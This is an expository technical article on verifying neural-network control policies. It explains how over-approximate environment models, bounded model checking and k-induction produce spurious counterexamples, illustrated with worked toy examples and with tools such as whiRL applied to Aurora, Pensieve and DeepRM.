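# Spurious counterexamples and refinement of environment models in neural policy verification

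## Policies, environment models and over-approximation

Neural policy verification is the attempt to prove that a system controlled by a neural network never does something its designers have ruled out. The network, called the policy, maps each observed state to an action. Engineers have trained such policies to steer robots, set the sending rate of internet traffic and schedule jobs in computing clusters. Testing can find failures in a policy but cannot show that there are none, because there are usually infinitely many possible states. A verifier covers all of them at once by translating the policy and the property to be proved into mathematical constraints.

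A proof about many steps needs constraints on the environment as well as the network, because each action leads to a new state to which the policy then reacts. These constraints form the environment model, which specifies the next states that may follow a given state and action. Real environments are often too complicated to write down in a form that a solver can handle, so the usual remedy is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real environment can do and possibly some things it cannot. If the verifier proves safety in such a model, the proof also holds for the real system. However, a violation found in the model may be a spurious counterexample, meaning that its trajectory contains a step that the real environment never takes.

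### Single decisions and whole trajectories

Much work on policies uses no environment model. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies verification methods by how much time they cover. Step-wise verification checks whether the policy can pick an unsafe action in a single evaluation of the network, for any input in a given set. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and its policy must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading close to the nominal one. An off-the-shelf network verifier can check this because the property doesn't depend on how the robot moves.

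Multi-step verification aims to determine whether any trajectory reaches an unsafe state, where each action the policy takes changes the state and the new state becomes its next input. Checking single decisions is not enough because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation as small errors compound. Only three of the methods in their comparison table are multi-step. They also find no standard benchmarks for the multi-step case, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time.

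The two groups are less distinct than the table suggests. The survey lists Marabou, a widely used network verifier, as step-wise, but other researchers have used it for multi-step questions by adding constraints that model the environment. Much of the difference between the two kinds of check lies in these constraints and whether they are correct.

### States, transitions and trajectories

A state x is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) defines a state as whatever the network receives as input. One of its cases is Aurora, a policy for internet congestion control, where the state is a record of recent packet loss and delay and the action is a change to the sending rate.

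The policy π is a layered neural network. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of values from earlier layers, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. A ReLU network uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Within any region where each neuron stays on one of its pieces, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Such policies can be small, as with Aurora, whose network has 48 neurons, and Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video and has 384.

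A transition relation E describes the environment. E(x, u, x′) is true when state x′ can follow state x after action u. It is a relation because several next states may be possible after the same action; the packet loss that Aurora sees next depends on other people's traffic as well as its own. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the same object for robots, as a set of triples of state, action and next state. Fixing the policy removes the free choice of action and leaves a relation between states alone:

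T(x, x′) holds exactly when E(x, π(x), x′) holds.

The start condition I(x) holds in the states where the system may begin, and the unsafe condition B(x) holds in the states it must avoid. A trajectory of k steps is a sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₖ in which x₀ satisfies I and every consecutive pair satisfies T. The system is safe for k steps if no k-step trajectory contains a state that satisfies B.

### Solver queries, and chaining k steps into one

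A query consists of constraints over a set of variables, and the solver determines whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. If one does, the solver returns SAT (satisfiable) and the assignment, called the witness. Otherwise it returns UNSAT. To prove a property, one therefore encodes its negation and checks that the solver returns UNSAT. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. To check that the output is always positive, one queries for an input whose output is zero or less. The solver can return SAT with the input (1, 1), for which the network computes −18, so the property is false.

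ReLU networks suit this treatment because each neuron has only two cases. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, the problem becomes a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve quickly. With n ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, so the main challenge is to rule out large groups of them without checking each one. Marabou takes this approach. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe its core procedure as sound and complete for linear and piecewise-linear constraints, meaning that its answers are correct and that it will reach one given enough time.

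A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can confirm it by evaluating the network on the witness. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and a proof of it may have to record every case split, of which there can be exponentially many in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Marabou can write out such proofs. Wu and colleagues report certificates for 113 of 180 benchmark queries on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For a policy in an environment, evaluating the network on a SAT witness confirms only the actions, not that the environment would really have moved from each state to the next.

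Bounded model checking extends the query to many steps. For a chosen k, it searches for a violating trajectory of at most k steps:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Since T contains the policy, the formula contains the network once for every step. In practice, one puts k copies of the network, all with the same weights, in a single query. The input of copy 0 is x₀ and its output is the action u₀. The environment's constraints tie x₀ and u₀ to x₁, which is the input of copy 1, and so on. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool that assembles such queries for Marabou. With three copies, their toy network with two inputs and one output becomes a network with six inputs and three outputs. The same method works for other questions about trajectories. Wu and colleagues describe its use on a robot navigation system, where the solver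 searched for infinite loops under an added constraint that the last state equal the first. It found some, and the robot has also gone round such loops in the real world.

Checking a ReLU network is NP-complete, and chaining t copies of a network with n neurons raises the worst case from 2ⁿ combinations of neuron states to 2ᵗⁿ. For Aurora's 48 neurons and five steps, that would be 2²⁴⁰ combinations. Solvers usually do far better than the worst case, but the work still grows with the number of steps, so bounded model checking normally begins with a small k and increases it as time allows.

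An UNSAT answer for k steps also does not rule out a violation at step k + 1. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) address this in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* with k-induction, which drops the start condition and searches for a violating sequence of k steps from an arbitrary state. If there is none, and a bounded check has covered the first k steps, the property holds for runs of any length. They proved in a few seconds, with k = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate when network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers its rate when conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours.

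### Over-approximation and the guarantee it gives

So far the formula has used the environment's own relation E. Suppose instead that the verifier works with a model M, also a relation between state, action and next state. M is an over-approximation of E if, for all x, u and x′,

E(x, u, x′) implies M(x, u, x′).

Every real transition is in the model, in other words, and the model may hold others besides. The guarantee follows in two lines:

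1. If the real system has a trajectory x₀, …, xₖ that reaches an unsafe state, then each of its steps satisfies E and therefore M, so the same sequence is a violating trajectory in the model.
2. Hence, if the model has no violating trajectory, the real system has none.

Soundness means that when the verifier returns "safe", no real trajectory violates the property. This guarantee assumes that the query encodes the network exactly or over-approximates it, that the start condition covers every state in which the real system can begin, and that the solver is correct. It does not depend on how close M is to E. A model that permits every conceivable transition is a valid over-approximation, but it is nearly useless because almost any unsafe state is then reachable in one step.

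The converse fails. Suppose an environment E has two states, 0 and 1, where state 1 is unsafe and the system starts in 0 and always stays there. The real system is safe. A model M with the real transition from 0 to 0 and an extra transition from 0 to 1 is still an over-approximation, but it has a violating trajectory. Line 1 of the proof uses the fact that every trajectory of E is also a trajectory of M. The reverse need not hold, because a trajectory of M may use a transition that E lacks. A SAT answer is therefore conclusive only if M and E coincide, as they do for some simple environments. Otherwise, it gives only a candidate counterexample.

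A verification guarantee depends on the environment model containing every real transition, not on how accurate the model is. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) make this point in *OVERT* about earlier work that fitted a piecewise-linear model to data from the environment and verified the policy against the fit. Such a model may be close to the truth everywhere and still omit some real transitions, so the absence of counterexamples in it proves nothing about the real system. If a looser model provably contains the real one, the absence of counterexamples does carry over to the real system.

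### An example with one curved term

A system with a single state variable is enough to show all of this at work, and the sections that follow return to it. The state x starts anywhere in [0, 1]. The policy is a network with one neuron, and the environment is deterministic:

u = ReLU(x − 0.5)

x′ = x − x² + 0.2u

The property requires x to be below 0.22 after two steps, so the unsafe condition is x₂ ≥ 0.22. The property does not restrict earlier values of x, and x₀ can be as large as 1.

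A solver for linear and piecewise-linear constraints cannot express the term x², and solvers that accept curved functions perform badly on neural networks. Sidrane and colleagues compared their method, which replaces each curved function with piecewise-linear bounds, with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear problems over the real numbers. On an inverted pendulum over 25 steps, with a network of two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, their method proved the property in 77 seconds, while dReal had not finished after 12 hours. On a second benchmark, with a rotating actuator over 15 steps, both succeeded, but their method took 79 seconds and dReal took 12,655.

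The example takes the same route. A new variable y stands in for x², under three linear constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ 2x − 1,  y ≤ x

and the model's transition is x′ = x − y + 0.2u, where y may be any value that the constraints permit. For this to be an over-approximation, y = x² must always be one of the permitted values when x lies in [0, 1]. It is:

- x² ≥ 0, because a square is never negative.
- x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)² ≥ 0.
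- x − x² = x(1 − x) ≥ 0, because neither factor is negative on [0, 1].

The two lower bounds are the tangents to the curve at x = 0 and x = 1, and the upper bound is the secant, the straight line that joins the curve's endpoints. When a curve bends upwards, its tangents lie below it and the secant joining its endpoints lies above it. Sidrane and colleagues use this fact to bound curved dynamics in general.

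The upper bound holds only on [0, 1], so the model must not leave that interval before the second step, and it doesn't. The next state is at least 0 because y ≤ x and u ≥ 0. Since y is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1, the difference x − y is at most the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. The control term adds at most 0.1, so the next state is at most 0.6.

The bounds touch the curve at both ends of the interval and are loosest in the middle. At x = 0.5, the true value of x² is 0.25, but the model allows any y from 0 to 0.5.

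With two copies of the policy, the full query is:

- Start: 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
- Step one: u₀ = ReLU(x₀ − 0.5), y₀ ≥ 0, y₀ ≥ 2x₀ − 1, y₀ ≤ x₀, x₁ = x₀ − y₀ + 0.2u₀
- Step two: u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ 2x₁ − 1, y₁ ≤ x₁, x₂ = x₁ − y₁ + 0.2u₁
- Violation: x₂ ≥ 0.22

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. Each has two cases, so four small linear programs decide the query.

This environment is simple enough that we can work out the real system's behaviour by hand. For x up to 0.5, the policy outputs zero and the next state is x − x², which is at most 0.25. Above 0.5, the next state is 1.2x − x² − 0.1, which peaks at 0.26 when x = 0.6. So x₁ is at most 0.26. The policy outputs zero there, and x − x² increases with x on that range, so x₂ is at most 0.26 − 0.0676 = 0.1924. The real system satisfies the property with some margin, so any solution the solver finds to the query above is spurious.

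## How an environment model produces violations that cannot happen

In the example with one curved term, the false violations come from loose bounds on y, the variable that replaces x² in the model. At x = 0.5, the solver may set y to 0, so the state stays at 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.25. Even when every equation is linear, a model can produce false violations if it loses links between variables, merges states that behave differently, or lets a run start in a state the real system never reaches.

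### How errors build up over several steps

The solver can set y to 0 at every step, so the model allows x to stay at 0.5 for ever. The real state keeps falling:

| Step | Highest x in the real system | Highest x in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.155 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.131 | 0.5 |

Errors in different steps also make each other worse. If the model were exact in the first step and used the loose bounds only in the second, the highest x₂ would be 0.26, which is 0.0676 too high. With loose bounds only in the first step, it would be 0.25, which is 0.0576 too high. With loose bounds in both steps, it is 0.5, which is 0.3076 too high, about two and a half times the sum of the other two errors. The error in the first step pushes the state up to 0.5, where the bounds of the second step are loosest.

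A general bound shows what controls the growth. Take a deterministic environment, and suppose that one real step, including the policy's reaction, stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L. Suppose also that the model adds an error of at most ε in each step. If eₜ is the gap after t steps between a trajectory of the model and the real trajectory from the same start, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + ε, and so eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

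With ε = 0.01, the gap after ten steps is at most 0.02 if L = 0.5, 0.1 if L = 1, and 1.13 if L = 1.5. Systems that pull nearby states together are therefore much easier to verify over long runs than systems that push them apart.

L depends on both the policy and the physics. A policy that picks from a list of actions can jump from one to another after a tiny change in its input, and no finite L covers such a jump. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil et al., 2026) reports an extreme case in CMARS, a policy that allocates wireless capacity in units. A change of at most 0.001 in the inputs moved its choice from 3 units to 29, out of about 30. If an environment model is off by 0.001 near such a point, the rest of its trajectory may differ greatly from the real one.

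Errors don't always grow this badly. The only direct measurements of build-up come from *VESPA* (2026), which studies decision-tree policies, not neural networks. Its verifier tracks a box, with one interval per state variable. On one control task, a single step typically made the box between 0.001% and 0.02% wider than necessary. On another, the researchers examined whole runs, dividing the start states into 1,024 regions for each of six policies. The verifier failed to prove 2,737 regions safe. Simulation found a real failure in 2,698 of those, so over-approximation can explain at most 39, or 1.4%. Over-approximation still had some effect, since in 16 of 21 cases, splitting a box into smaller ones let the verifier get past the step where it had first failed.

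### Variables that reality ties together

Suppose two connected tanks always hold one litre of water between them. Each can hold anything from 0 to 1 litre, so a model that records only these two ranges also allows both to be full at once. A property that limits the total to 1.5 litres fails in this model, even though the real total is always one litre. Any verifier that works with boxes (a separate range for each variable) loses correlations like this one, and it can lose more at every step. The per-step figure from *VESPA* does not include this loss, because it compares the verifier's box with the smallest box around the true set of states, not with the set itself.

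Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, has the same problem. Its inputs include the measured throughput and download time of recent video chunks. For a chunk of known size, either number determines the other, but solvers for piecewise-linear constraints can't express the relation because it multiplies two variables. Eliyahu and colleagues worked around this by checking only queries that fix one of the two, which avoids spurious combinations but limits the results to the fixed values.

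A model can also allow impossible trajectories by leaving out a dependence between steps. Suppose a robot's wheels slip by some constant but unknown factor s between 0.9 and 1.1, so that each 1-metre command moves it s metres. It drives ten steps out and ten steps back. The real robot returns exactly to its starting point, whatever s is, because the same s applies in both directions. A model in which s can change at each step allows 1.1 on the way out and 0.9 on the way back, which leaves the robot 2 metres from where it started. With a hundred steps each way, it would be 20 metres off. Each step of this trajectory is possible, so checking transitions one at a time would not rule it out. To exclude it, the model must use the same s for every step.

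### Merged states and fractions of a job

Some verifiers divide the states into a finite number of groups, called abstract states. The model has a transition from one abstract state to another if at least one state in the first can reach at least one state in the second in one step. Suppose a robot enters a 10-metre-wide room from the west and always turns back after 1 metre, and there are stairs beside the east wall. If "in the room" is a single abstract state, the model has a transition from "outside" to "in the room" and, because the room includes positions next to the stairs, another from "in the room" to "on the stairs". Together they form a two-step path down the stairs, although the positions the robot can enter from outside are not the ones next to the stairs. An abstract state can also contain states in which the policy chooses different actions, which leads to the policy-spurious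 paths covered in "Splitting abstract states with new predicates".

An environment model can also produce false violations by letting whole-number variables take real values. Take a computing cluster with 10 units of memory, where each job needs 4. At most two jobs fit, so at least 2 units are always free. Linear programming is much faster when every variable may take any real value, so a model built for it might allow 2.5 jobs. The memory is then full, and a property that requires 1 free unit fails. Mixed-integer solvers also begin by allowing fractions, but they split cases until the variables are whole numbers again, so their final answers have this problem only if the model itself drops the whole-number requirement.

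### The Aurora congestion controller in whiRL

The 2021 tool whiRL illustrates these simplifications in a complete verification problem. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) presented whiRL's predecessor, Verily, as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Both tools combine a transition relation with bounded model checking.

whiRL's version of Aurora has 48 hidden neurons and 30 inputs. The inputs are the ten most recent observations of three quantities:

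- The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far.
- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so a value of 2 means that half of them get lost.
- The latency gradient indicates whether the delay is rising or falling.

The single output raises the sending rate if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The original network used a smooth activation function that Marabou doesn't support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained. Their results apply to this variant, which earned a reward similar to the original's.

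The transition relation works as a sliding window. In a transition from x to x′, each of the three lists drops its oldest value, shifts the other nine by one place and adds a new value at the end. This fixes 27 of the 30 numbers in x′ exactly, which rules out most pairs of states and makes the search much smaller.

Only three new numbers remain, and they contain everything the outside network does in response to the policy. The constraints on them are weak. According to the paper, the policy's output in x determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry of x′, but none of the three listed quantities is a sending rate, and the paper gives no equation for how delay or packet loss responds to a change of rate. The property under test does limit the new values. For a property about excellent conditions, every latency gradient must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, every latency ratio between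 1.00 and 1.01, and every sending ratio must equal 1. Within those limits, the solver can choose any values at each step, whatever the policy has just done.

The model is a valid over-approximation as long as the real measurements stay within its limits, but it leaves out cause and effect. A sender that keeps raising its rate on a real link eventually fills it, and the delay goes up, whereas in the model conditions can stay excellent forever at any rate.

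Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties of Aurora. Three are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. To find a violation of one, whiRL searches for a cycle in which the good thing never happens. The fourth is a safety property about a single decision.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually changes | No violation for k up to 10 |
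| In excellent conditions, the rate eventually goes up | Violated at k = 2 |
| Under heavy packet loss, the next action lowers the rate | Violated at k = 1 |
| Under lasting heavy packet loss, the rate eventually goes down | No violation for k up to 8; timed out after 24 hours for k = 9 and 10 |

In the violation at k = 2, the policy keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum and then stays there. The model's lack of cause and effect probably doesn't matter much here, because a network would plausibly stay uncongested while a sender slows down. The violation at k = 1 doesn't use the transition relation, because it is a single state in which the policy keeps its rate constant despite high and fluctuating losses. It could be spurious only if no real network produces that history of 30 numbers.

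Pensieve's transition relation has a more visible gap. The paper lists four conditions: the histories shift by one place, the number of remaining chunks falls by one, the last bitrate matches the policy's choice, and so does the size of the last chunk. None of them relates the amount of video in the playback buffer to the previous amount. In reality, each download adds 4 seconds of video while playback uses up as many seconds as the download took. A client with 4 seconds in its buffer that fetches the next chunk in 1 second has 7 seconds afterwards. Under the four conditions, it could have 4 seconds or 40. Kazak and colleagues included the buffer update in their description of the same system two years earlier.

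For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a run in which Pensieve downloads a short video at the lowest resolution even though conditions are good. Whether a real client could follow those exact runs depends partly on their buffer values. The opposite property, that Pensieve doesn't keep choosing higher resolutions when conditions are bad, had no violation for the same values of k. Adding the missing buffer rule would not change that result, because the rule could only remove runs.

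### Start states that are never reached

k-induction can return a spurious counterexample even when the transition relation is exact, because it drops the start condition. For a safety property, the induction query asks for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by an unsafe one.

A piece moves along a track with positions 0 to 7, where 7 is unsafe. It starts at 0, and the policy moves it two places forward, except from 4 or 6, where it returns the piece to 0. The piece cycles through 0, 2 and 4, so it is safe. With k = 1, the solver finds that 5 is safe and leads to 7, so it returns SAT. The piece never reaches 5, but the query doesn't exclude that position. With k = 2 the solver finds the sequence 3, 5, 7, and with k = 3 it finds 1, 3, 5, 7. With k = 4 the query is UNSAT because no position leads to 1. Together with a check that the first four states from 0 are safe, this proves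 safety for runs of any length.

So a SAT answer from the induction query doesn't show whether the system is safe. The starting position may be unreachable, or there may be a real violation further on. The usual next step is to increase k, but this doesn't always help. If the environment could also hold the piece still at position 1, a sequence could begin with any number of 1s, and the query would be SAT for every k. One remedy is to add an invariant, a condition that holds in every start state and that every transition preserves. "The position is even" is an invariant here, and it removes 1, 3 and 5 from the query.

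whiRL 2.0, the second version of the tool, also from 2021, combines the two searches. As the conference slides of Amir and colleagues describe it, the tool starts at k = 1 and looks both for a violation of length k and for a proof by k-induction. If neither search succeeds, it increases k by one and tries again.

Aurora is a special case because Eliyahu and colleagues had already declared every state a start state. A congestion controller, they reasoned, has to work from any starting point, since internet routes change and other traffic comes and goes. The induction query and the bounded query therefore begin from the same set of states, and neither can start from a state that is unreachable in the model. For a safety property, any state in which the policy misbehaves is itself a violation of length one, so one copy of the network is enough to check the property.

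Liveness properties still need longer runs. The solver searches for k consecutive states in which the desired event doesn't occur. If the query is UNSAT, no run can go that long without the event, so the property holds. A SAT answer is still inconclusive, but for a different reason. The event may occur one step later, and only a cycle shows that a run can avoid it forever.

The property that whiRL had failed to settle shows how much computation this can save. whiRL took hours for each of k = 7 and k = 8 and then timed out, having excluded only short cycles. The k = 5 proof by Amir and colleagues took about four and a half hours and covers runs of any length with only five copies of the network.

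Their other proof, at k = 2, needs a correction or at least a caveat. The paper describes it as showing that Aurora eventually *raises* its rate in excellent conditions, but that is the property that whiRL had found violated, also at k = 2. Both results can't be true of the same network. The slides of Amir and colleagues list "eventual change" and "eventual increase" as separate properties, so the proof most likely concerns the weaker one, that Aurora doesn't keep its rate constant for ever. (A later section takes up a reported error in a whiRL property.)

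An environment model that treats every state as a start state can include impossible states. Aurora's inputs are related, since a delay that rises over ten observations should normally show up in the latency gradients too. But the model allows histories that combine steadily rising latency ratios with gradients that indicate falling delay. A counterexample that starts from such a history violates the property as written, but it may never happen on a real network.

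### Leaving out input fields

Amir and colleagues also made queries smaller by leaving some of the policy's input fields unconstrained. They did this for Pensieve and for DeepRM, a policy that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The network still reads these fields, but without the constraints that linked them to the rest of the state, the solver can give them any value.

Pensieve's count of remaining chunks goes down by one with each download. A query can free this count, letting it take any value in its range at each step. If the solver still returns UNSAT, the property holds for every possible count and therefore for videos of every length the range allows, which is more than the original query would have shown. If the solver returns SAT, the trajectory might have 3 chunks left at one step and 40 at the next. Such a trajectory is spurious, and it arises because the query no longer requires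 the count to fall by one.

When the counterexample is spurious, whiRL 2.0 solves the original query with all its constraints. This is the simplest possible refinement, because it goes straight from the coarse model back to the full one. A spurious answer therefore adds solving time but can't lead to a wrong conclusion about the original query. The method saves time if the small query is much faster and often returns UNSAT. It doesn't help when the freed fields matter to the policy's decision, since the tool then has to solve both queries.

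A better transition relation would help less for DeepRM. whiRL found violations of three of DeepRM's four properties at k = 1, each within seconds. Two of these three properties require the policy to start no job when the processor and memory are fully in use, one with five small jobs waiting and the other with five large ones. Like Aurora's violation at k = 1, all three violations involve a single decision and no transition.

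### What has followed since 2021

Later tools have kept whiRL's basic design. The sliding window reappears in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), which uses Aurora as a case study and describes such windows as common in computer networks. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a tool that implements both bounded model checking and k-induction. In describing the transition condition, the paper states that the next state depends on random factors as well as on the policy's action.

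*Canopy* (2024) builds verification into the training of a congestion controller. Its verifier measures how far the controller is from provably satisfying a property, and training uses that measure as feedback. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes more than 100 Aurora agents trained on simple network scenarios with mostly low congestion, and considers a harder setting with far more congestion and packet loss.

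The most recent of these studies, by Zangooei and colleagues, drops the transition relation. It examines how Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS react to small changes in their inputs, for every input history within given ranges. The analysis covers each history regardless of the trajectory that led to it, so a proof of safety carries over to the real system, as with any over-approximation. The approach also suits current tools, because single-step verification is still the most mature area, according to Marzari and colleagues.

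When each Aurora input was limited to 70% of its full range, all three solvers proved all three properties. With the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three, and the other two ran out of time. These violations involve inputs outside the 70% ranges, and the method can't determine whether a real network ever produces such inputs. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that users can exclude a counterexample that looks uncommon by narrowing the ranges. This preserves the guarantee only if the excluded histories are impossible. If they are merely rare, the new proof no longer covers some situations the policy will encounter.

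### False violations from a simplified network

Simplifying the policy instead of the environment can also produce false violations. A well-known method by Yizhak Elboher, Justin Gottschlich and Guy Katz (2020) shrinks the network by merging neurons in a way that keeps its output from ever falling below the original's. If the smaller network never exceeds a limit, the original doesn't either.

A network with inputs a and b between 0 and 1 and output ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) computes the distance between a and b, which is at most 1. Merging its two neurons by taking the larger weight for each input and adding the output weights gives 2·ReLU(a + b). The merged network's output is never below the original's, but at a = b = 1 it is 4, while the original's is 0. A property that limits the output to 1.5 therefore holds for the original network but fails for the merged one.

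This kind of false violation is much easier to detect. The original network is available as an exact formula, so one can run it on the input from the counterexample to check whether the violation is real. If it isn't, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Neither step requires a simulator or other knowledge of the environment. In the queries described above, whiRL and whiRL 2.0 give Marabou the full network, so any spurious counterexample they return comes from the start condition, the transition relation or a freed input field.

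## Checking a counterexample by replaying it in a simulator

Running the original network is enough to detect a spurious violation caused by simplifying the network. If the environment model may be at fault, the check also needs a concrete simulator, an executable version of the environment that serves as the reference. Replay means running the policy in the simulator from the counterexample's start state and comparing the result with the trajectory the verifier reported. The check's reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy, a problem covered in "Ruling out counterexamples when the true environment is not known exactly".

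### The procedure

Replay takes the values in the solver's witness through seven steps:

1. Extract the start state, the actions and the environment choices.
2. Run the real network on each reported state and compare its action with the reported one.
3. Check that the start state satisfies the start condition, and set the simulator to it.
4. Run the simulator for k steps. The policy reacts to the simulator's current state, not to the reported one, and the environment makes the extracted choices.
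5. Compare the simulated states with the reported ones, within a small tolerance.
6. Test the property on the simulated run.
7. If the two runs differ, record the first step at which they do. The last state they share is the failure state.

Environment choices are values that the real environment could pick freely, such as the amount of other traffic on a network. Some extra variables are not environment choices. In the example with one curved term, y stands in for x², which has only one correct value for each x, so replay discards y and the simulator computes the square. Some environment choices have no variable of their own. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) gives a sample script for the tool Reinfier in which each state value may rise by at most 0.5 if the action is positive and fall by at most 0.5 otherwise.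 Here the environment's choice is the size of the change, which can be found by subtracting each state from the next.

Reading the values back can take some bookkeeping, because solvers rewrite queries before solving them. Wu and colleagues describe how Marabou merges variables it finds to be equal and removes constants, so it keeps a map from the old variable numbers to the new ones.

Step 2 separates errors in the network's encoding from errors in the environment model. If the network picks a different action on the reported state, the cause is rounding or a faulty translation of the network (a forgotten rescaling of the inputs, for example), and changing the environment model will not fix it. This check must use the network that the solver analysed, which for Aurora is the retrained ReLU variant, not the original controller.

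For the example, the solver can return this witness: x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, with both actions and both values of y equal to 0. The network does output 0 at 0.5, so step 2 finds nothing wrong. The simulator then computes x − x² + 0.2u at each step:

| Step | Reported state | Simulated state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

The counterexample and the simulated run diverge at step 1, so the failure state is x₀ = 0.5. The simulated run ends at 0.1875, below the limit of 0.22, and satisfies the property. The failure state also helps identify the cause, which is the loose bounds on y at 0.5.

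The idea of a failure state predates neural policies. *Towards Abstraction in ASP with an Application on Reasoning about Agent Policies* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2018) describes a planning method that starts from a trivial abstraction and refines it at the failure states of abstract trajectories, in the spirit of earlier work on model checking by Edmund Clarke and colleagues. The section "The refinement loop and what keeps it sound" explains how a failure state leads to a better model.

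A variant of step 4 sets the simulator to each reported state and runs it for one step. In the example, this shows that both reported transitions are spurious, while the full run identifies only the first. But the one-step variant misses errors that take several steps to appear, such as a wheel-slip factor that changes halfway through the robot's trip.

### What a replay proves

If the simulated run violates the property and its start state satisfies the start condition, the violation is real. Checking the start condition matters most for counterexamples from k-induction, which can begin in unreachable states. In the example of the piece on a track, a simulator set to the unreachable position 5 will move the piece to 7, so the replay matches the counterexample at every step even though the system is safe.

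The simulated run can also violate the property without matching the reported trajectory. Suppose the example's limit were 0.18 instead of 0.22. The reported trajectory would still be false from step 1 on, but the simulated run would end at 0.1875, above the limit. Step 6 tests the property on the simulated run even after the comparison has failed, because stopping at the mismatch would miss a real violation.

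If the runs differ and the simulated run is safe, the reported trajectory is not real. When the environment is deterministic and the witness gives the complete start state, only one run is possible from that state, so the replay also rules out any other violation from it within k steps. Runs from other start states may still be unsafe. With a limit of 0.19, for example, the replay from 0.5 would end safely at 0.1875, but a run from 0.6 goes to 0.26 and then ends at 0.1924, which is above the limit. Every run that starts between about 0.53 and 0.67 also ends in a violation.

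A counterexample that gives a single trajectory with all its choices filled in is spurious if that run doesn't exist, but one that stands for many trajectories is spurious only if none of them exists. A failed replay of one trajectory therefore leaves the rest unchecked, and there can be very many. In an example from Saribatur and Eiter, a robot looks for a missing person in a grid whose obstacles it doesn't know, and its designers want to know whether its policy always succeeds. A counterexample that leaves the obstacles open covers every possible layout. If each cell is either free or blocked, a six-by-six grid has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, layouts.

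Such a set can be searched by replaying many of its members, chosen at random or by an optimiser. Finding one matching run shows that the counterexample is real, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is spurious unless the search covered every case. With the limit of 0.19, about 14% of the start states in the example lead to a violation, so twenty random starts would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If the violating region were a thousandth as wide, twenty starts would almost always miss it. Testing in general has the same weakness. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that the conclusions of simulation-based methods depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover the real ones.

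### Checking a whole path

Showing that no run matches requires a solver query over all the candidates at once. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) splits this question into an exact part and one that takes little compute. The verifier works with abstract states, and an unsafe path in the abstraction comes with a sequence of operators. An operator consists of a condition on the state, an action, and a rule that updates the state. Two operators may share an action, so one action can have several outcomes. The sequence fixes the operator at each step, and with it the environment's choices, so only the concrete start state remains to be determined.

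The exact part checks the path without the policy. For longer and longer prefixes of the path, a solver determines whether the operators can be applied one after another from some permitted start state, and finally whether the last state can be unsafe. If the solver finds no such start state, the path is transition-spurious, meaning the environment has no matching sequence of transitions. This result covers every start state in the abstract state where the path begins. The queries take little compute because they contain no copy of the network.

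If the path passes, the solver has produced a concrete sequence of states that ends in a violation. The next step, which takes little compute, is to run the network on each of these states. If the network picks the required action every time, the violation is real. Otherwise, the path is policy-spurious for this start state, meaning that its transitions exist but the policy doesn't follow them. The first state where the network picks another action is the failure state.

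A failed replay rules out a counterexample only for the start state that was replayed. Suppose a cart starts at position 0 or 1, the action "right" moves it four places, and positions from 4 up are unsafe. The policy chooses "right" at position 1 but not at 0. For the abstract path "start, right, unsafe", the solver may return the sequence 0, 4, which fails the check because the policy does not choose "right" at 0. The sequence 1, 5 follows the same abstract path and is a real violation.

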